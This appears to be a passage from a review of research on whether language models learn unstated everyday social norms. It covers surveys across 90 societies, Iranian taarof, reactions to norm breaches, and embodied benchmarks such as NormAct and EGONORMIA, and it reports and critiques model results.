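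The analogy is loose in other ways. Ordinary writing holds far more indirect evidence about queuing than OpenCLIP's captions held about left and right, because captions are short and people complain about queue-jumpers but not about which side of a dog a cat is on. But people largely agree about the colour of a banana, whereas norms are disputed between groups. An object's typical colour also has no counterpart to approval or disapproval, so a model's success with colours is better evidence that it can estimate how often people queue than that it can tell they mind queue-jumpers.

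The value of asking people directly carries over best. No increase in scale would reveal which way the care home's residents walk round their common room, but somebody could ask them, just as Kamath and colleagues asked for negations.

### When the text states a default

Descriptions of people are closer to social norms, because they show whom a writer regards as the ordinary case. *Introducing MARB* (Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez, 2025) quotes two captions from a standard set of photographs. One describes "a little girl" and the other "an Asian girl", presumably because the first writer saw no need to mention that the girl was white. Linguists call the feature that people mention "marked" and the one they leave out "unmarked". In 20 billion words of online news, mostly American, "Black woman" made up about 1.6 per cent of the mentions of a woman and "white woman" about 0.5 per cent, although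 the United States has far more white women than Black women.

Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez added such descriptions to thousands of ordinary sentences and measured how much less predictable each sentence became for a model. Adding a person's race had less effect in sentences about women than in sentences about men, most noticeably for "Asian". Most racial descriptions were also more common for women in the news text. The three models in this part of the study had therefore learned a habit that few writers would state.

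Models can misclassify sentences that state a default people usually leave unsaid, such as that someone is White. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2026) examines a common test for racial bias, in which researchers change only the group that a sentence mentions and ask a model whether the sentence is positive, neutral or negative. In one set, most models mislabelled positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when the sentences mentioned White people than they did on average across the groups. The effect was milder for bland definitions, such as one of a "White cartoonist" as someone who specialises in drawing cartoons.

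Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that the models are reacting to unusual wording, since writers seldom mention that somebody is White, rather than showing a real bias against White people. This resembles the experiment in which readers began to doubt that John usually paid after being told that he had paid the cashier. But those readers drew a conclusion about John, whereas the models may only have learned that "White" often appears in writing about racial conflict. Testing this would require training a model from scratch on text that mentions every group's race equally often, which would be very expensive.

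Newer models may be less affected, but the evidence is mixed. Averaged over three sets of sentences, Llama-3 and Mistral showed the smallest differences between groups in how often they gave wrongly negative answers. On one of those sets, however, they were among the models least likely to mistake a sentence about White people for a positive one.

The same problem could affect tests of norms. A prompt saying that a passenger faced the lift doors and did not sit on the floor is unlike almost anything people write. If a model treated the passenger as suspicious, the cause might be the strange sentence rather than a failure to learn how people behave in lifts.

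### What people sense, and what comes up unasked

If the argument from the body is right, models should have the most trouble with what people feel and do. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,400 words that thousands of people had already rated. The ratings covered how exciting a word such as "flower" is, how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and how much they experience it by moving their torso.

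Xu and colleagues then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. For properties that do not refer directly to the senses, such as excitement or pleasantness, they found no sign of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons. They also found none in 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for bodily movements, and all six of these involved GPT-4.

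GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were not. Their advantage over the text-only models tended to be larger for properties closely connected with sight. They also differed from the older models in other ways, but a general improvement would not obviously favour sight, so the result supports the view that images supply some of what writing lacks. It doesn't show that training on photographs teaches a model how far people should stand from strangers, because the comparison didn't include questions about distance.

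The gap may also be easier to close than it looks. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions a later study in which further training on some of the human ratings improved models substantially. As with the captions, asking people for the missing information and giving it to the model worked.

A comparison of more recent models suggests that scale helps with some tasks more than others. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on two kinds of task. In one, the models rated how strongly 751 nouns relate to things such as colour, emotion and social life. Larger models did better. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people.

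In the other task, the models named whatever properties or situations came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into sensory, emotional, social and purely verbal associations, and compared the mix for each noun with people's answers. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, against an estimated 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models were not reliably better. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotional ones than people did.

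The human figure is higher than one person would score against a group's average, because it compares the averages of two groups. But this does not explain why the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover these aspects of meaning when a question names them, but do not draw on them as people do in free answers. If the same is true of norms, a large model could correctly rate standing too close to a stranger as rude, but leave out the discomfort when describing a ride in a crowded lift.

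## Do models know everyday norms when asked?

Researchers have also tested models' knowledge of social norms directly, by asking people how acceptable a behaviour is in a particular situation and comparing a model's answers with theirs. A good score shows that the model has learned enough about a norm to state it, but not that it will follow it.

### Sitting on the floor of a lift

In January 2023, 555 Americans rated how appropriate everyday behaviours are in different situations. The survey paired each of 37 behaviours, such as talking, flirting, belching and sitting on the floor, with each of 15 situations, such as being on a bus, in a church, in a lift or at a job interview, for a total of 555 combinations. Each person rated 50 combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each combination received about 40 ratings.

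In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used these ratings to test four models. For each combination, such as reading in church, they asked each model five times to estimate the average rating that people in the United States would give, with up to two decimals, and averaged the answers. A model's score was its mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimates and the real averages. They scored each participant the same way, by how far that person's own ratings were from the averages.

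The models have an advantage because they can answer in decimals, while a person who thinks 6.4 is right has to choose 6 or 7. The researchers therefore also scored the models' estimates after rounding them to whole numbers.

| Model | Error with decimals | Error with whole numbers | Participants beaten with decimals | Participants beaten with whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
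| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

With decimals, GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than every participant did. With whole numbers, it beat all but two of them.

The models' estimates also accounted for most of the variation in the average ratings, from 82 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 91 per cent for GPT-5, with GPT-4.5 at 89 per cent. GPT-5's estimates therefore reflected the differences between combinations slightly better than GPT-4.5's did, but placed the combinations less accurately on the scale.

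This is good evidence that models have learned many norms that people seldom state. Hardly anyone writes about sitting on the floor of a lift or whistling in a public toilet, and no etiquette book covers all 555 combinations. A model that had learned only the norms people state would probably have done much worse.

The study is a weaker test of the argument from the body, because the survey did not ask about quantities that people sense rather than name, such as how close to stand to a stranger. All 37 behaviours have ordinary names, and people either do them or don't. Strimling and colleagues conclude that their results challenge "strong versions" of the theory that people need bodily experience to learn a culture. That seems right, but the results don't show that models know the limits people sense without naming them.

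### Mistakes the models shared

When one model rated something too high or too low, the others tended to err in the same direction. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The table shows some of GPT-4.5's largest errors and the other models' errors on the same combinations. A minus sign means a model rated the behaviour as less appropriate than people did.

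| Combination | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Mumbling at the cinema | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Kissing at the cinema | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Drinking water at a job interview | 5.39 | +2.46 | +2.89 | +1.46 | +1.96 |
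| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |

Strimling and colleagues think that three of the models took reading in church to mean reading privately during the service, while people thought of hymns, prayers and scripture. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may have made a similar mistake about reading in class, taking it to mean something like secretly reading a novel. If so, the models misinterpreted the phrase and may still have learned how people behave in church. GPT-5 made the opposite error about church and was almost exactly right about class, so learning from text doesn't make these mistakes inevitable.

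The researchers suggest that the word "mumble" led the models to underrate how acceptable mumbling is at the cinema. People usually use the word as a criticism, but a low mumble is the most considerate way to say something during a film. This resembles the exceptions that writers tend to leave out, since nobody complains about a remark too quiet to disturb them.

The result for kissing at the cinema looks more like reporting bias. Films and novels often show couples kissing in the back row, and the researchers suspect that such scenes outnumber descriptions of sitting behind them. They call all these explanations speculative and do not explain the result for the glass of water. Career advice may be responsible, since advisers often tell nervous candidates to accept a glass.

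### Did the models really beat people?

The mathematician Olle Häggström remarks in *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025) that the contest was rigged in people's favour, because the right answer was by definition what people say. This is true of people as a group, whose average could not be wrong. But each participant competed alone, and the comparison was unfair to them because the researchers asked them for their own view, while asking the models to predict the average.

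The size of this disadvantage depends on how much people disagree. If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of σ, then people's ratings differ from the average by a typical distance of:

average miss = σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 × σ

The published figures allow a rough estimate of σ. The typical uncertainty in a combination's average was 0.32 points. With about 40 ratings per combination, this implies a standard deviation of 0.32 × √40, or about 2 points. A participant who knew exactly what the average American would say, but gave her own opinion instead, would miss the average by about 1.6 points, more than twice GPT-4.5's error. A model could therefore outperform a group of such participants even if it knew the norms less well than any of them.

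The models had room to improve. GPT-4.5 missed the averages by 0.68 points, whereas even a perfect predictor would have missed by about a quarter of a point, because each average came from a sample of people.

Strimling and colleagues anticipated the objection and reply that a person who rates how appropriate something is reports a shared standard more than a personal taste, so each rating is also an estimate of what the group thinks. This is partly right. Someone who sees no harm in whistling in church may still give it a low rating because he knows the congregation would disapprove. But people's own views can differ widely from their guesses about others' views, as with the Saudi men who underestimated one another's support for women working outside the home.

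People also use rating scales differently. A lenient participant who rates everything one point above the average may know exactly which behaviours are worse than others, but is still counted as one point off on every question. Strimling and colleagues accept that a direct comparison would require giving people and models the same task.

A model might predict an average better than most people do simply because its training text comes from a vast number of writers. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* reports that some researchers call language models a "distilled form of crowdsourcing" for this reason. The average of many people's guesses is usually closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses, so anything that pools many people's opinions should beat most individuals at this task, even if it understands no more than they do.

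The study also cannot establish its suggestion that the models learned the norms from text alone. Developers had trained all four models further on human feedback, which can teach norms directly, as when a person marks down an answer that recommends belching at a job interview. Some of the models had also learned from images. And because the survey extended a 1974 study by Price and Bouffard, the training text may have described older ratings of some of the same combinations. Testing a model before its later training would help separate these sources.

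The models' estimates still closely match the average ratings, but for these reasons "better than 96 per cent of people" is a poor description of how well the models know American norms.

### Ninety societies

Norms that most Americans share are the easy case for a model. Collins's argument implies that models should do worse on norms that differ between groups, because their training text mixes the groups. Testing this requires asking the same questions in many places.

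The Global Study of Everyday Norms, reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations, such as a funeral or a party, on a six-point scale from −2.5 to +2.5. To satisfy local ethics reviewers, the researchers left kissing out of the survey in Saudi Arabia, and both kissing and flirting out in Kuwait.

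In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) then asked four models to predict the average rating in each society. They explored the question with GPT-5, publicly registered two predictions, and then tested three newer models. Both predictions held for all three.

For each of the 150 combinations, the researchers compared how much the models' estimates and the real averages varied between societies. They also calculated how well the estimates matched the real pattern of which societies are stricter about the behaviour and which are more relaxed.

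| Model | Estimated differences between societies, as a share of real ones | Correlation with the real pattern | Respondents beaten in the average society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | .27 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | .24 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | .23 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | .33 | 58% |

The models thus made societies look much too similar, and predicted only weakly which societies were stricter about what. Sampling error in the survey explains little of this. After correcting for it, the estimated differences were still only 47 to 54 per cent of the real ones. Correcting for noise in the models' answers as well raised the correlations to between .26 and .40.

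The models did much better at ranking the combinations within a single society, where the correlations averaged .83 to .87. The two results are compatible because people in most places agree about most of these norms. Nearly everyone thinks shouting at a funeral is worse than eating in a restaurant, so a model that gave the same answers for every country would do well in each of them, even though its answers would reflect none of the differences between them.

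The last column of the table shows that the models did far less well against individual respondents across the 90 societies than in the American comparison. In their worst societies, they beat only 2 to 17 per cent of respondents. Foreign norms are only partly responsible for the drop, because this survey also used a different scale and the models rated bad behaviour as too bad and good behaviour as too good. A model's advantage over individuals still depends heavily on the survey and the society.

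Questions in English might not bring out everything a model has learned about norms. For 16 societies and 30 combinations, Eriksson and colleagues asked again in the language of the local survey. The correlations rose by .04 to .12, and the estimated differences between societies grew but remained too small. They grew most for Claude Opus 4.6, from 41 to 82 per cent of the real differences, but its correlation with the real pattern rose only from .24 to .29.

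Algeria and Saudi Arabia can be compared directly because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the real differences between the two, whether asked in English or Arabic. The language of a question can indicate roughly which part of the world it concerns, but not which of the countries that share that language.

When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to the ones they gave for the United States. For the fourth, the United States ranked second. These answers were not especially close to what Americans in the survey had said, so the models seem to default to their own picture of America. Research on broader values is consistent with this. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimated those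 of others.

Norms also change, and the models were poor at estimating how. A survey around 20 years earlier had covered 120 of the combinations in 26 of the societies. Eriksson and colleagues had the models estimate the ratings for both periods, and compared the estimated changes with the measured ones. The correlations were .24 for GPT-5 and .23 for Claude Opus 4.6, but they disappeared when the researchers left out the ten combinations that involved listening to music on headphones. GPT-5.4 was unsuccessful with or without those combinations. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro still did better than chance without them, with a correlation of .35.

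People noticed the spread of headphones and presumably wrote about it. They may have written less about crying, which became more acceptable in all 22 countries for which the global study reports changes by behaviour. This fits the idea that people record a change in norms mainly when something visible goes with it, but it is only one example.

The survey's participants were mostly students and were not chosen to represent their countries. But the averages for students alone were almost identical to those for all participants, and GPT-5 did hardly any better when asked specifically about university students. The survey's results on religious belief and similar matters also agreed fairly well with those of representative surveys. So the choice of participants probably explains little of the models' failure.

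### Kissing, newspapers and reporting bias

The models were much better at some behaviours than others. The table gives GPT-5's correlation with the real pattern of differences for ten of the 15 behaviours. It also shows the share of people who thought vulgarity was the main problem, out of those who called the behaviour vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless.

| Behaviour | Correlation with the real pattern | Share calling it vulgar |
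|---|---|---|
| Kissing on the mouth | .62 | 55% |
| Flirting | .58 | 46% |
| Cursing | .42 | 46% |
| Listening to music on headphones | .31 | 10% |
| Laughing out loud | .28 | 16% |
| Arguing | .16 | 15% |
| Bargaining | .12 | 13% |
| Using a mobile phone | .12 | 8% |
| Reading a newspaper | .11 | 8% |
| Talking | .07 | 13% |

All four models put the behaviours in much the same order. Societies might differ more about vulgar behaviour, which would give a model more variation to predict. After the researchers allowed for this, accuracy still rose with vulgarity in every model. It did not rise in the same way with how inconsiderate or senseless people found the behaviour.

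Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences when vulgarity is involved. This is easy to believe, since travel guides warn couples about kissing in public, newspapers report on couples the police have stopped for it, and novelists build plots around it. But if people in one country mind someone reading a newspaper on the bus slightly more than people in another do, hardly anyone from either country will mention it.

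This is the closest any study has come to testing reporting bias for social norms. Such a test requires measures of the actual norm, a model's estimate of it, and how much people write about it. The earlier studies of colours and everyday actions had all three, but did not concern norms. Here the norms come from a large survey, the estimates from the models, and vulgarity serves as a rough stand-in for how much people write about a norm. The models did worst on the most ordinary behaviour, as reporting bias predicts.

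The stand-in is the weak point because nobody counted how often people write about each behaviour. There were also only 15 behaviours, and three of them (kissing, flirting and cursing) were far more vulgar than the rest. The finding for GPT-5 held when the researchers removed any one behaviour, but it is still largely a comparison of those three with the other 12.

Another plausible explanation is that models infer some norms from a country's general values. The global study found that societies which put more weight on individual freedom and care than on purity and loyalty are more permissive in general, and especially about vulgar behaviour. A model could therefore predict that people in a religious, conservative country frown on kissing in the park, even if its training text never mentioned parks. It would have no comparable basis for predicting how they feel about newspapers. Similarly,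 the blind participants could infer an animal's fur but not its colour.

Some developers publish the text they train on, so researchers could help decide between these explanations by measuring how often that text discusses kissing, bargaining or talking in each country. If reporting bias is responsible, a model should be more accurate about the behaviours and countries that its training text covers more fully, even among behaviours that nobody considers vulgar.

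### Offers that people should refuse

A rating on a scale is a crude summary of a norm that consists mostly of knowing what to say next. An elaborate example is taarof, an Iranian form of ritual politeness in which people often don't mean what they say. At the end of a ride, a taxi driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time," and the passenger should insist on paying. A passenger who just thanks the driver and gets out has misunderstood the offer, even though that response would be polite in many countries.

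For *We Politely Insist* (2025), Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues wrote 450 short scenes set in Iran and had five models from 2024 reply as one of the characters. In about 70 per cent of the scenes the character should use taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place. For example, an employee whose boss offers coffee should at first decline, but a chief executive whose employee has brought a traditional tea to a meeting should try it. Another model, GPT-4, judged whether each reply met the expectation the researchers had written down. Its verdicts agreed with human ones in 94 per cent of a sample of 50.

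| Who answered | Correct where taarof was expected | Correct where it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| People who grew up with Persian as a heritage language | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The human groups had only 11 members each, but the differences between them are large. The models answered about as well as foreigners did. The models' replies were usually courteous. A program that detects politeness classified 84 per cent of the replies from Llama 3, a model made by Meta, as polite, but only 42 per cent of Llama 3's replies were appropriate in Iran.

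The models failed at least partly because they didn't apply norms they had learned. When the researchers translated the scenes into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent, GPT-4o's rose by 33 points, and the other three also improved. Most people who write dialogue in Persian practise taarof, so a model that continues a Persian conversation in the usual way will tend to produce it too. An English scene about a taxi in Tehran seems to elicit replies that follow English speakers' manners, even though the scene names the country.

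This gain was much larger than the one Eriksson and colleagues obtained from local languages, probably because the tasks differ. A model can learn how people refuse or make counter-offers from other conversations, but no conversation contains a small difference between two countries' average ratings. Llama 3 also improved from 37 to 58 per cent when given 12 solved examples in English. Further training on other scenes from the set raised its score to 79 per cent, close to the native speakers'.

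Some correct replies were based on bad reasons. GPT-4o scored 44 per cent when the other character was a woman and 31 per cent when it was a man, in scenes where the norm was the same for both. In one scene it insisted on paying for dinner, as taarof requires, but explained that the man customarily pays, although the researchers had never said that its character was a man. If a test scored only the offer to pay, this reply would have counted as knowledge of taarof, but the model had applied a stereotype that happened to give the same answer.

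Much has also been written about taarof, because foreigners find it baffling and scholars find it interesting. Gohari Sadr and colleagues took their 30 types of it from 15 academic and cultural sources. The benchmark therefore shows that models from 2024 could fail to apply a well-documented norm, but it is less informative about norms that are missing from text.

### Who will object, and how

Knowing a norm includes knowing what will happen to someone who breaks it. Social scientists use the term "metanorms" for the norms about how to respond to a violation. For example, a sister may tell a man that he drinks too much, but a stranger on the train should probably keep quiet.

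In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang, Bicchieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know everyday norms. They took 450 breaches, such as wearing a friend's underwear, from a collection of everyday situations and showed them to 871 Americans. The participants said how the offender and various onlookers would feel, and what the onlookers would and should do. The researchers then put the same questions to six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

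People's expectations depended heavily on how well the onlooker knew the offender. Doing nothing made up 22 per cent of the reactions they expected from family and close friends, 38 per cent of those from colleagues and acquaintances, and 60 per cent of those from strangers. Direct confrontation fell from 35 per cent among family and close friends to 8 per cent among strangers.

The models predicted gossip and verbal confrontation more often than people did. Their predictions were least accurate for strangers, who usually don't react, although the commercial models and one open model did shift towards inaction for them. When asked what onlookers should do, rather than what they would do, the models tended to replace gossip with confrontation. People preferred restraint in answer to both questions.

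The models also predicted that close friends and relatives would be angry with the offender, but they predicted shame or guilt about what he had done less often than people did. These two feelings made up about 19 per cent of the emotions people expected, and between 4 and 11 per cent of those the models predicted.

One would expect this error from a reader who took written accounts at face value, since people seldom write about queue-jumpers whom everyone let pass. All four models in the 90-society study erred in the same direction, rating behaviour as somewhat less acceptable, on average, than respondents did.

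Rai and colleagues suggest three possible causes: the training text may over-represent outrage, later training may reward models for giving decisive answers, and safety rules may push models to condemn bad behaviour. They tested only models that had gone through this later training, so their results cannot separate the three. Running the same test on a model trained only to predict text would help, because if that model were just as severe, the training text would be the more likely cause.

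The true gap may be larger than the study found. Its breaches came from stories posted on Reddit, and a breach that someone thought worth posting probably provokes more reaction than most. The human answers were also expectations rather than observed reactions, and Rai and colleagues note that people often overestimate how harshly others will react. If the participants did so, the models exaggerated expectations that were already too severe. Someone who asks a chatbot how the neighbours will take a late-night party could then expect hostility from people who would have ignored the noise.

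## Do models follow norms that nobody has mentioned?

Someone who asks a model how rude it is to push into a queue has already told it that the queue matters. A person sent to collect a parcel is told only about the parcel, and has to notice the people waiting and join the back of the queue without being reminded. A model could therefore condemn queue-jumping when asked about it, but still jump the queue when given an errand like this.

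### Errands with an unstated rule

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 550 scenes in a simulator. In each scene, a model decided what a simulated person should do. It received a picture from that person's viewpoint and a second picture with the objects numbered. It also received an instruction, such as "You need to wash your hands", and a list of 18 permitted actions, including picking something up, speaking to someone and waiting. The model replied with one or more actions, the simulator carried them out, and the model could then continue for up to two more rounds.

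In every scene, the planner could reach the goal either by respecting a norm or by breaking it. Zhao and colleagues scored the goal and the norm separately. They scored only the planner's actions, so a planner that wrote about the importance of queuing and then went to the front got no credit for following the norm.

There were 11 errands, each in 50 versions with different layouts and viewpoints. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro attempted every version under three conditions: given only the errand, given the errand and a reminder of the general kind of norm (such as "Please follow traffic rules"), and given the errand and the rule itself.

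| Instruction | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Errand alone | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| Errand and kind of norm | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Errand and rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

When the planners were given only the errand, they reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials. But in 779 of the 1,650 trials, nearly half, they reached it by breaking the norm.

The averages hide large differences between errands. The next table shows how often the three planners together followed each norm.

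| Errand, and what the norm required | Errand alone | With kind of norm | With rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the road, using the crossing | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |
| Collect a toy, waiting in the queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Ask the way, without interrupting a conversation | 68.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
| Take a toy bear, first speaking to the person in the way | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Answer someone, walking up to them first | 33.3% | 31.3% | 74.7% |
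| Wash hands, leaving no tap running | 21.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Mop the floor, putting the mop back afterwards | 0.0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
| Eat some bread, washing the bowl | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Find a friend's ball, staying out of someone else's bedroom | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Get a drink at a friend's house, without helping oneself | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| Rest after shopping, offering a grandparent the seat first | 7.3% | 32.0% | 49.3% |

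In the bread errand, the instruction said that the planner was hungry and wanted to eat the bread on the table, which was in a bowl near a sink. The planner reached the goal if it ate the bread, and followed the norm if it also washed the used bowl. Over 150 trials, the planners ate the bread 64.7 per cent of the time and never washed the bowl. A general reminder changed nothing. When the instruction included the rule about shared tableware, they washed the bowl in 64 trials, but in nine of those they didn't eat the bread.

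Zhao and colleagues take such gains as evidence that the planners could often follow a norm but did not do so without help. That is true of the bowl, but the task in that errand was to eat some bread, and a run ended as soon as the planner judged its task complete. The bowl and mop errands were the only two in which the planners never followed the norm without help, and both required tidying up after the goal had been reached. The planners may have failed to account for these norms, or they may have treated the task as already complete.

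The planners failed in a different way on the queue and road errands. They waited their turn in only about a third of trials even when told not to cut in line, and telling them to use the crossing barely helped. Ignorance can't explain this, because the rule was in their instructions. Reporting bias can't explain it either, because people often complain about queue-jumpers. These errands depended on moving to the right place, so the planners may have had trouble working out where the queue ended or how to get to the crossing.

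Stating a rule could also make a planner too cautious. When planners were told not to interrupt people who were talking, they obeyed in 92.7 per cent of trials, but they both obeyed and asked somebody for directions in only 42.7 per cent. Without the reminder, they did both in 56.0 per cent.

### Facts helped more than rules from a database

The planners might have broken a norm because they hadn't learned it, or because they had learned it but didn't recognize that it applied. To find out which, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro other kinds of help in the same scenes.

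One kind of help was a short, human-written description of the relevant facts. For the queue, it described several people already standing in an ordered line near the pick-up point, without stating the rule or what to do. Another kind was five norms without facts, which a search program chose for each scene from NormBank, a database of more than 150,000 norms for particular situations.

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
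|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five norms from the database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| The kind of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A sentence from a small trained model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| The relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Describing the facts raised compliance almost as much as stating the rule, while adding norms from the database hardly raised it. A sentence about an ordered line would help Gemini only if it had already learned that people wait their turn. It had evidently learned most of these norms but failed to apply them to what was in the picture.

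Other work also suggests that the planners had this knowledge. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, asked five models about five norms. GPT-4o, which is older than any of the planners, answered 98.75 per cent of the questions correctly when the situation was described in writing and 92.5 per cent when it was shown in a picture.

The descriptions also indicated which visible facts mattered, because somebody who knew the norm had chosen what to mention. Grice's maxim of quantity applies here too, since a reader who is told that there is a sink near the bread will wonder why anyone mentioned it. Some descriptions went further. The one about the bedroom added that the planner needed "to consider whether you should enter", which is close to stating the norm. A fairer test would use descriptions by people who did not know which norm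 each scene was about. If compliance stayed near 67 per cent, the planners' main problem would be seeing what was in the scene. If it fell back towards 22 per cent, the problem would be working out which of the visible things mattered.

The database's 24.5 per cent result counts more against the way the norms were chosen than against general norms. Nobody checked whether the five norms fitted the scene, and a search based on the instruction, the place and the visible objects could easily return irrelevant advice. The simple reminder to follow traffic rules or respect privacy also contained no facts about the scene, yet it doubled Gemini's compliance. Gemini could apparently identify some of the relevant facts itself once reminded.

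Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model to write a sentence about what was relevant in a scene, which Gemini then used to plan. The small model identified the right norm in 67.3 per cent of scenes, and Gemini's compliance rose to 50.2 per cent. But the small model was trained only on 1,100 generated pictures of the same 11 errands, so the result doesn't show that it would identify other kinds of norm.

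### How much the low scores mean

Zhao and colleagues report no scores for people, so the figure of 24.7 per cent is easy to misread. Some people cross the road wherever it is convenient, and many leave a bowl in the sink until after lunch. The planners' failure would seem much less serious if people had followed these norms in 60 per cent of the scenes than if they had done so in 95 per cent.

The researchers chose the norms themselves, and some are debatable. In the errand with the ball, a friend asks a guest to help find a ball, which turns out to be in someone else's bedroom with the door open. Many guests would take the request as permission to step in and fetch it. The researchers accepted only telling the friend where the ball was, and they counted picking up any object as a violation. Strimling and colleagues, by contrast, took their norms from a survey.

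The 550 scenes are also closer to 11 tests than to 550, because they are 11 errands in 50 versions each. A planner that overlooks a norm about mops will fail all 50 versions of the mopping errand, so the average depends heavily on which errands the researchers chose. With more errands like asking the way and fewer like washing the bowl, the average could have been twice as high.

These objections weaken the comparison between conditions much less, because the scenes, goals and scoring stayed the same and only the added text changed. Whatever people would have done, the planners followed far more of these norms after somebody had mentioned them.

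Simulated scenes also leave out most norms of physical behavior. Only one errand measured the distance between people. In it, the planner had to be within a fixed range before it spoke, but it was not penalized for standing too close.

### Choosing an action in real videos

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the artificial scenery by using real footage from Ego4D, a collection of videos by people wearing cameras in daily life. Each clip stops at a moment of decision, and the model chooses what the wearer should do next and why. In one clip, another person is stuck in mud. The wearer could step in to help free the person's boot, keep a polite distance and shout encouragement, take another route, or stand on dry ground and let the person hold on. The last is correct because it helps without getting a second person stuck.

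The test has 1,853 such questions. People scored 92.4 per cent, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 53.9 per cent. On 200 questions that more people had checked, the model scored 64.7 per cent.

More recently, *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reran 543 of the questions in which somebody besides the wearer was present. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right action in 66.9 per cent of them and GPT-4o in 56.7 per cent. Gemini's score is 25 points below people's, but the two aren't directly comparable because the people's score is for the full set. The selected questions seem to be easier, since GPT-4o had chosen the right action for only 45.1 per cent of the full set.

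Jung and colleagues then replaced the option "none of the above" with what another person in the clip was doing. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped to 32.4 per cent, and it chose the new option more than half the time. Using an action from an unrelated video instead had little effect, so changing the option alone does not explain the drop.

Copying other people is often a good way to follow a norm. A visitor to an unfamiliar church can stand or sit when everyone else does. In some clips, the other person's action may have been acceptable for the wearer too. To rule this out, Jung and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions about photographs in which the roles could not be shared. At a baseball game, for example, someone standing behind home plate has to act as the umpire, even if the photograph clearly shows the batter. The best model, GPT-5.4, got 66.1 per cent of the questions right, compared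 with 94.5 per cent for one person who answered 200 of them.

GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 per cent when the right answer was to watch or listen, but only 50.9 per cent when it was to do something. Many social norms depend on roles in this way. For example, a waiter should clear the table, but a diner should not.

Rezaei and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on 100 questions and attributed over 70 per cent of the errors to poor judgement about norms, and less than 25 per cent to misperceiving the scene. This is consistent with NormAct, where human descriptions of the scene helped so much, because those descriptions both identified objects, such as a sink, and conveyed that they mattered. A survey by Zamani and Ziaeetabar (2026), *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*, likewise finds that models identify visible objects more reliably than they interpret actions and intentions.

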